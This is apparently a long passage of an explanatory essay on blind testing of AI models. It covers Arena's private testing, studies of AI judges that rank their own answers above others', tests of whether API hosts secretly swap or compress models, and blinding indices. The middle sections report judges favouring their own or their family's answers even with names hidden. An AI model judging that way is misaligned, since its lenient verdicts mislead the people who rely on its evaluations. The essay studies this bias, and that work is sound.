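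A rough calculation supports the lower figure. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the standard error after 3,000 votes is at least 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. That is far below 100 points, but twice the gap between first and second place in November.

Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that were actually different, and these scored 1097 and 1059. Arena argued that helping companies find their best version is good. A company that releases the higher-scoring version may be releasing a better model, or it may be releasing one whose style suits Arena's voters.

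Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. It keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly withdrawn 205 models while listing only 47. Since September 2025 it has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release, which should gradually remove the benefit of a lucky score. It has not accepted the critics' main demand, that every score be permanent and public. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model.

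Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. To measure the benefit of this data, they trained a model on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the lack of improvement elsewhere suggests that the model had mainly learned to do well on prompts like Arena's. A company with more of the site's data has more opportunity to train its models to do the same.

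## AI judges that favour their own answers with names hidden

People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so developers and researchers often have an AI model judge them, as Keeman and Keeman did to score empathy. Sometimes the judge is one of the models being tested. Hiding the names stops it from choosing answers by name, but it may still prefer answers that resemble what it would have written.

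### Better answers or a lenient judge

A model acting as judge shows self-preference when it ranks its own answers higher than other judges rank the same answers. A count of wins can't show this, because the model's answers may be better. A model that chooses its own answers over a rival's in 80 of 100 comparisons has judged perfectly if its answers were better in exactly those 80.

Bias is easier to detect when researchers can check the judge's verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs and then judge whether each program would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38 per cent of the tests they had failed, compared with 2 per cent for programs by unrelated models. Part of the gap arises because mistakes by models that program well are harder to spot. But when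 the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as lenient with its own in three of the four difficulty bands.

A judge may pick its own answer without favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when checking the program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) partly controlled for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own inferior answer with its votes for another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of general instructions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39 per cent probability of being the better one. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32 per cent, so only about 7 points could be due to self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to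 four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained significant. The control is a good one, although the models were mostly small or old. It can't remove the effect of a repeated misreading, because the judge would still be more likely to accept its own particular mistake than another model's.

### Eight models rank eight unnamed answers

Medical advice is harder to check than a program, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, compares how different judges rank the same answer. The researchers took 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then saw all eight answers, unnamed and in random order, and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers instructed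 the judges not to try to identify which model had written an answer.

The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias}=\text{average rank from the other judges}-\text{rank from its own model}.$$

Suppose the other seven judges rank an answer 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th, an average of 4, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The bias is 4 − 2, or +2 positions. If the model had ranked it 4th, the bias would be zero. Writing a good answer doesn't in itself raise a model's bias score, because the other judges also rank good answers highly.

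All eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of 1.22 positions (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average ranks below are calculated from the reported biases and the share of rival answers that each judge placed lower than its own.

| Judge | Average rank from the other seven | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
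| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

A count of wins can mislead. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's bias could not have been much more than one position, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average. Its bias of 0.97 was close to that limit, so the figure doesn't show that it was a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

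The measure also slightly exaggerates each judge's favouritism, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, which lowers the average rank those answers get from outside judges. If all eight judges move their own answers up by *d* positions, the measured bias is 8*d*/7, so a bias of 1.22 would mean that they moved their own answers up by about 1.07 positions.

Scores show self-preference less consistently than ranks do. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them more than two positions higher. This can happen when a judge scores every answer strictly but scores its own less harshly than the rest.

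The judges also scored answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, which might have suited some models' writing styles. When the researchers removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 positions, about the same as before. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on conversation length, but still clearly above zero.

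These figures don't show that the judges were wrong. A model that recommends one drug as the best treatment may also rank answers that recommend it above the rest. Answer Rank Bias counts this agreement about medicine as well as any preference for a style. Physicians' rankings of the same answers would help separate the two, but the researchers had not completed that review.

Other researchers have found that self-preference is common but not universal. Margalit, Avram and Taig (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models judge one another's answers to 420 questions, and most scored their own answers higher than the other models did. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers in medical conversations, while two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

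A judge may also favour other models from its own company. In the Stanford-led study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own answers. They still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Replacing a judge with another model from the same family is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

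### Revealing the names

For 200 of the medical questions, the judges also ranked the answers with the models' names attached. Their average bias was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The difference of 0.094 positions is statistically significant but small, about 8 per cent of the bias. The bias was slightly stronger with names hidden, which suggests that it did not depend on the judges seeing their own names.

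This check can't detect an effect that names have on all judges equally. If the name "Claude Opus 5" made all eight judges rank an answer one position higher, the rank from its own model and the average rank from the others would improve by the same amount, and Answer Rank Bias wouldn't change. The result therefore shows that names had little effect on the gap between how models rank their own answers and how other judges rank them, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the rankings themselves.

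A model may also fail to recognise its own name, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done. Similarly, the models in Desai and colleagues' test rarely named recent versions.

### Experiments that change only the label

An experimenter can measure the effect of a name directly by keeping the text the same and changing the label. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* did this in 2025 with 30 blog posts, ten each by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The same three models judged the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels.

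Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45 per cent of the time when they had no label, 11 per cent when they carried its own name, and 51 per cent when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47 per cent of the time without labels, 60 per cent with correct labels, and 18 per cent when they were labelled "Gemini". Labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of particular qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12.

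The paper states that, under one set of false labels, judges consistently favoured text they believed to be their own. Its figures don't support this, because under those labels Gemini favoured posts it had been told were Claude's. Reputation is a better explanation, since the name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, whichever model was judging. Claude favoured posts more when they were labelled as its own, which could be self-preference, but could equally be the same preference for the name that the other two judges showed. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only ten titles.

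In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues separated self-preference from reputation by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of model names. "Your own selection" refers to a different model for each judge, so the reputation of any one model can't explain why all the judges favour that label.

Chae and colleagues also ran a test without the models' own prose. Ten models each chose 20 sentences to use in a story from a fixed list of 200 describing events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. The judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection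 under both labels, so half of the labels were false.

Labelling a selection "your own selection" raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with labelling it "another language model". Whether the judge had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with no label, six of them scored selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's.

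The effect also appeared when the same ten models judged 90 research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.1.

### What remains when the names are gone

The label experiments show that a judge's verdict can depend on who it is told wrote a text, so hiding the names removes one source of bias. Some bias remained in the medical study, where judges that saw no names still judged their own answers more favourably than the other judges did. The cause must therefore lie in the answers themselves.

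Chae and colleagues' unlabelled trials fit this explanation. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference was effectively zero (0.003 points). The selections contained no prose by the models, so a judge had no familiar phrasing or layout to prefer. But they were also much simpler to judge than medical advice, so this comparison can't show whether self-preference was absent because the selections lacked the models' style or because they lacked their arguments.

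Removing names also leaves plenty of clues to which model wrote an answer. Dietrich (2026) tested this in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, using a system where several AI models analyse political statements and see one another's work. Dietrich had earlier proposed removing the models' names from the prompts to stop them favouring their peers, assuming that short analyses written in a fixed role would reveal little about which model wrote them.

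That assumption proved wrong, because a small classifier could usually tell which model had written a text. Dietrich had Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models analyse 55 statements with the names removed, and trained the classifier on the results, along with texts by two other models labelled "unknown". On analyses of 24 new statements, it scored 0.978 out of 1 on F1, which combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. One clue was that GPT-5.2 often wrote "not verifiable as stated".

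Without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right author from four names 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Dietrich gives the chance rate as 20 per cent, which would be correct for five options. With 40 labelled examples, Claude was right 99.6 per cent of the time. It was not especially good at recognising its own texts. It recognised 79 per cent of them, which Dietrich treats as evidence of self-recognition, but 97 per cent of Gemini's.

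This experiment tested recognition, not its effect on scores. Dietrich's companion study, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), measured scores. Dietrich reports that removing the names reduced the effect of identity but did not eliminate it. Hiding names in only one of the places where they appeared gave a misleading result, because effects in opposite directions had been cancelling out.

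### Whether a judge has to recognise its own text

An AI judge could favour its own answer because it recognises the answer as its own, or because the answer is organised and phrased in the way it rates most highly, whoever wrote it. Telling the judge to ignore authorship can't help in the second case, because authorship didn't affect its choice.

Several results suggest that models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine models whether they had written particular answers. When judging code that they recognised as their own, the models overlooked failures 1.88 times as often as in unrelated models' code. The ratio was 0.72 for their own code that they didn't recognise, meaning they judged it more strictly than unrelated models' code. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that models tend to favour the answer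 they believe they wrote, and that models worse at recognising their own text show weaker self-preference.

Judges may instead claim answers as their own because they rate them highly. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to claim text that they consider good. When asked which of two answers they had written, models did well if the other answer came from a weaker model, but often did worse than chance if it came from a stronger one. A judge that misses the faults in a program may therefore claim it because it looks correct, and this alone could produce much of the pattern in the code results. In Pombal and colleagues' medical conversations, the ratio for recognised answers was 1.01, which means virtually no self-preference.

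St. Amand and colleagues came closer to testing whether recognising their own text causes models to favour it. They trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and a Qwen model moved its own up by 0.45, while a small Llama model mostly moved its own down. When the researchers also trained GPT-OSS to label Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to label a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own, it moved that model's answers up by 0.33.

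This is the best evidence that recognition can create a preference, because the favoured model changed with the claimed identity. But the training may have taught a simpler habit. In the version with the largest effect, the models learned to pick whichever of two answers was in a certain style, and they may have kept picking that style when the question changed from "which is yours?" to "which is better?".

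There is also evidence that a judge can prefer model-written text in general without favouring its own. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. After allowing for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general preference for AI text, the judges favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and so has a stake in whether models share one taste, but the analysis uses another group's public data. It is good evidence against a large self-preference in those five models, but limited evidence about the newer ones in the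 medical study.

A judge may favour its own answers because their wording is familiar, even without recognising them as its own. Żatuchin cites research in which judges gave higher scores to text whose wording was predictable to them, whoever had written it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues found that recognition was a better guide to self-preference than predictability, but their estimates for less predictable text were very imprecise.

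Chae and colleagues reject familiarity as a major cause because their AI judges did not favour their own unlabelled selections, even though each model had a characteristic way of choosing. But their experiment is a weak test of familiarity, because every model selected from the same stock of ready-made sentences and so had no familiar wording of its own to favour.

On present evidence, recognition can strengthen self-preference, but nobody has shown that self-preference requires it. The medical study can't show whether it does, because the researchers did not ask the judges which answers they thought were theirs. Even if they had, the replies would need careful interpretation, since a judge might claim the answer it had ranked first.

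## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Users of AI services often complain that a model has got worse while its name has stayed the same. They suspect the company has swapped it for a cheaper one, compressed it or let it degrade. This resembles the amplifier dispute, because some people are sure they notice a difference and others put it down to expectation. In both cases, the question is whether people can tell two things apart, not which they prefer. Recognising a model can spoil a blind preference vote, but here the tester wants to measure it. Anyone who can reliably tell the service's answers from the genuine model's by the text alone has shown that the two differ.

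Companies such as Meta publish the weights (the numbers produced by training) of some models, and many hosts run these models for paying customers. The customer sends prompts through a programming interface and usually gets back only text. A host can save money by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, or by running a smaller model. Researchers call one host's copy of one model an endpoint.

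### Why a single trial tells so little

Unlike an amplifier playing a recording, a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, because it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. With randomness switched off, the answers never matched exactly. A customer therefore can't show that a service has swapped the model just by finding that two answers differ.

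In an ABX trial of two models, the tester sends the same prompt to both and shows a judge their answers, labelled A and B. The tester then sends the prompt again to one of the models, chosen at random, and shows the new answer as X. In an audio test, X is the same sound as A or B. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so X may match neither answer, and it may differ from A even if the same model wrote both.

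Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word. Model A answers "teal" 70 per cent of the time and "blue" otherwise, while model B answers "teal" only 20 per cent of the time. The subject picks whichever answer matches X, and guesses if A and B gave the same word. If *p* and *q* are the two models' shares of "teal", the chance of being right is

$$\frac12+\frac{(p-q)^2}{2}=\frac12+\frac{0.5^2}{2}=0.625.$$

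These models answer very differently, yet the subject would reach 12 out of 16 only 22 per cent of the time. Someone who already knew how often each model gives each answer would say "A" for teal and "B" for blue, and would be right 75 per cent of the time from a single answer. If X gave twenty answers, all from the same model, about 14 would be teal if it were model A and about 4 if it were model B. A tester who said "A" for nine or more teals and "B" otherwise would be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time.

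### Comparing two collections of answers

A suspicious customer knows which model the service is supposed to run, but usually has no specific alternative to use as model B. He wants to know whether the service is running anything other than the named model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, collects many answers from each, and tests whether both collections could have come from the same distribution.

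Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let *y* and *y′* be two answers from the trusted copy, *w* and *w′* two answers from the service, and *k* a measure of how similar two answers are. Then

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(w,w')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)],$$

where 𝔼 means the average over many pairs of answers to the same prompt. The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If one model wrote everything, answers are as similar between the collections as within them, and the MMD is zero.

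For the two colour models, let *k* be 1 when the words match and 0 when they don't. Two answers from A match 58 per cent of the time, two from B 68 per cent, and one from each 38 per cent, so the MMD is 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.5. The success rate in the ABX trial above equals 1/2 + MMD/4. The MMD therefore measures the same difference as the trial, but it uses every pair of answers instead of three answers at a time.

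Longer answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. This is crude, because one extra word at the start shifts everything after it, but it detected differences with fewer answers than the alternatives they tried. To check whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recalculate the MMD each time. The result is significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original.

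In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77 per cent against versions of a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words.) For swaps between different models, power was 100 per cent except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, so that ordinary rounding would not make it fail. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, along with three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper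 discloses that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together.

A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from the genuine model's, but not why. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B gave less varied answers than the genuine model, which could happen if the service used a lower temperature than the researchers requested. The distance (MMD) between Perplexity's version and the genuine model was 0.03, the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company. Even a large MMD is therefore weak evidence of a swap. A pass is a null result, so its value depends on the test's power.

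### Compressed versions of the same model

A compressed version of the named model is harder to detect than a different model. Sun and colleagues had trained classifiers that told five chat models apart 97 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues used the same method to try to distinguish eight 8-bit versions of models from their full-precision originals, training four types of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version and 10,000 from its original. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

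A tester could in principle overcome this by pooling answers, but even if a classifier were right 51 per cent of the time, it would take about 15,000 answers to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it beat chance. Cai and colleagues also tried the MMD test on 8-bit versions. Its power stayed below 20 per cent for smaller models. It did better with larger models, but not when only a small share of the service's answers came from the 8-bit version. When that share was one in five, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

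In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) compared judging one text with judging several side by side. They trained full-precision models to recognise answers written by 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of themselves. When the models saw one text and had to choose among the three versions, accuracy rose only from 33 per cent, the chance level, to about 38 per cent. When they saw two texts and had to say which came from a named version, it rose from 50 to about 61 per cent. In this two-text test, they did better than chance when one text came from the 4-bit version, but not when they had to tell 8-bit from 16-bit. When they saw all three texts together, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85 per cent of the time.

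Having something to compare with helped, as it did with the first Michigan switchbox. But the judges were trained AI models, not people. The researchers had also removed questions that all three versions answered identically, which made the task a little easier than a customer's would be.

A customer with difficult problems could be worse off with the 8-bit version of a model, even if nobody can tell its answers from the original's by their style. On a set of mathematics problems, the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B scored 15 per cent, against 20 for the original. The difference was smaller on a test of general knowledge, where the 8-bit version of the larger Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent against 78.2, and few users would notice it.

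### Forty one-word questions

Parikh's method is close to the colour example. It asks a model everyday questions such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet", to be answered in one word, and compares the answers with stored profiles of 94 models. Each profile contains up to eight answers per question. The method gives every model *m* a score,

$$\sum_i\log\frac{n_i+0.1}{N_i+V_i/10},$$

and names the model with the highest. The sum runs over the answers *i* that the tester received. For each one, *n* is the number of times model *m* gave that answer to the same question in its profile, and *N* is its total number of answers to that question. *V* is one more than the number of different answers from all models. Suppose one model said "teal" six times out of eight, another never did, and *V* is 20. The fractions are then 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "teal" favours the first model by 61 to 1. Adding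 0.1 keeps one unexpected answer from ruling a model out completely.

From forty answers, the program identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. The profiles came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. To test whether they would work elsewhere, Parikh queried ten of the models through the host DeepInfra under random code names, with two answers to each question, and recorded the program's guesses before reading the key. The program identified all 10 models using all the questions and 8 using the best twenty, and one of the two misses was almost a tie. With only ten models, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 69 to 100 per cent and 44 to 97 per cent respectively. DeepInfra is also one of OpenRouter's hosts, so some of the stored answers may have come from it.

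Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 of them matched the model they claimed to be. The other four show how many explanations a mismatch can have:

| Claimed model | Closest match at first | Rank of claimed model among 94 | Result of follow-up tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model, Gemma 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably K2.5 with reasoning switched off |
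| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The evidence against the first endpoint is very strong. When asked its name, it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts. OpenRouter billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as for Gemma 4. Genuine copies of Maverick counted 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh reported this, the host replied that it was running Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Six days later, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

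The evidence in the two unresolved cases is weaker. Their closest match changed between runs, and both endpoints seem to have added hidden text before the tester's message, which can alter a genuine model's answers. The Mistral endpoint belongs to Mistral itself, so if it was running the wrong model, it was probably running a newer release under the older name.

A compressed model can still match, because the method finds the closest of 94 known models, and a compressed Llama is still closer to Llama than to any of the others. Of the 92 endpoints that matched, 18 differed significantly from other hosts' copies of the same model.

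The questions are also public, so a dishonest host could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Cai and colleagues describe this trick for standard benchmarks. The tester therefore has to keep the host from recognizing the test, as well as hiding the identity of X as in an audio test.

### Honest differences and partial swaps

Hosts may change a model's answers for legitimate reasons. They choose their own default temperature, add instructions or apply penalties that discourage repetition, and often don't document these changes. According to research that Parikh cites, the MMD test wrongly rejected correct models 67 per cent of the time when a host had added instructions. A host can also swap the model for only some requests, which a customer is less likely to notice.

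Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. They run the claimed model on their own computer and calculate how surprising each of the service's answers is to it:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

For each token *t*, *s* is the surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave that token), *H* is the expected surprise, and *σ*² is the variance of the surprise. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising, while using another model for one request in ten makes a few answers much more surprising. The researchers therefore first find the temperature that brings the average *z* closest to zero, which removes most of the shift shared by all the answers. They then count the answers with *z* above 3 and flag the service if there are more than five to eight in 200, depending on the model and the type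 of request.

They tried this on 26 endpoints they had reason to think honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each. They also simulated services that swapped a tenth of their answers. With 200 requests, the test's power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 such cases. The MMD test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the cases where they compared the two tests.

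The method was weakest against the most likely swap, an older release of the same model. In tests with long answers, it missed one deployment of Qwen3.6 27B substituted for Qwen3.8 27B at least 93 per cent of the time, even when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers. Another endpoint's host openly adds its own instructions, and the method flagged that endpoint in 79 per cent of tests with short answers and 99 per cent of tests with long ones. The method also requires the model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for GPT-6 or Claude.

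Customers of those companies have no trusted copy, but they can compare a service with its own past. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for very short prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to reply with either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model will usually shift those odds, so a few samples a day are enough to reveal it. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public changelog explained one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

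### Complaints that proved right

Some of the people who found GPT-5 disappointing on its first day were reacting to a breakdown in the software that picks a model for each question. Altman admitted the fault in a statement that Willison reproduced, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The fault can't explain complaints that continued after the repair, and it doesn't show that the people who complained on the first day could have told the faulty service from a working one in a blind test.

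Anthropic had a longer episode in August and September 2025. It reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that one fault degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and that another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. A third was discovered later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models intentionally, thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the faults, and admitted it had taken too long to notice them.

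These faults were hard to confirm because they were intermittent. According to Chauvin and colleagues, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak. Suppose a user who could recognise every faulty answer took an ABX test between the faulty service and a healthy copy. If he said "faulty" when X was visibly bad and "healthy" otherwise, he would be right 58 per cent of the time, and would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting at least 12 of 16 trials right. But if the healthy copy never produced odd characters, a single answer that contained them would be good evidence of a fault. For intermittent faults, collecting the worst answers works better than averaging over all of them, and the detailed reports that Anthropic received were probably more useful than a vote would have been.

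### Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the model, mainly its programming tool Claude Code. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. From 26 March, a fault kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. One of the later tests, which used a broader set of tasks, showed a 3 per cent drop. The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

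Anthropic says that its API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude, was not affected. If so, users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but those who concluded that Anthropic had swapped or compressed the model were wrong. The only evidence on this point is the company's own account. Its explanation does fit the uneven complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

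Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. People's standards rise as they get used to better models, so some would have complained even if nothing had changed. But most of the tests described here would also have missed the problems, because they send short, separate prompts directly to the model, which had not changed. To check this complaint, a tester would have had to run the current and February versions of Claude Code on the same long tasks, including sessions left idle for more than an hour.

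## Checking whether a blind held, and what to do when it failed

The simplest check on a blind is to ask evaluators, after each judgement, which model they think wrote each answer. The tester records the preference first, so that the question can't influence it, and accepts "don't know" as a reply. Surge AI doesn't report asking this about GPT-4o and GPT-5, and medical researchers rarely report such a check either. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, a review article, cites a sample of 1,599 blinded clinical trials, of which only 31 reported testing the blind.

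### Bang's blinding index

Clinical researchers who do ask often summarise the replies with Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{right guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all responses}}.$$

Suppose 55 of 100 evaluators name the models correctly, 15 get them the wrong way round and 30 say "don't know". The index is (55 − 15)/100, or 0.40. It would be 1 if everyone were right, 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 if everyone were wrong. People who guess blindly are right about as often as they are wrong, so the 15 wrong guesses imply about 15 lucky ones among the 55. That leaves about 40 evaluators who recognised the models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the index runs from 0.26 to 0.54.

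Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as cut-offs for a successful blind. They call these ad hoc, and consider the index and its interval more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict. In one of their examples, renowned soloists compared new violins with old ones and guessed which were which. They were right 33 times and wrong 31 times, and answered "don't know" five times, so there is little sign that they could recognise an old violin.

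Researchers calculate the index separately for each treatment, because one group's index can mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 people who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 people who received the sham version also thought it was real. Nearly everyone held the same belief, so belief could explain little of any difference between the groups. Similarly, a voter who attributes every answer to ChatGPT will be right about all of ChatGPT's answers without recognising any of them.

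Someone who answers "don't know" may also have a hunch. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial with 13 patients in each group. The index was 0.15 in one group and 0.31 in the other. When the researchers replaced the "don't know" replies with forced guesses, the values became 0.38 and 0.08. In groups this small, a net change of three people in each is enough to cause those shifts. Still, a tester loses nothing by recording the "don't know" and then asking for a guess.

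### Correct guesses without bias

A high index shows that evaluators could often tell which model wrote which answer, but not that this changed their votes. They may have identified the models from the quality of the answers. Someone who believes Claude writes the best code will tend to attribute the better of two programs to Claude, and if Claude's programs are better, the guess will usually be right.

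*The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, a study of psychedelic microdosing, calls unblinding "benign" when patients guess their treatment because they feel better. It calls unblinding "malicious" when they recognise the treatment by something else, such as a side effect, and their expectations then improve the results.

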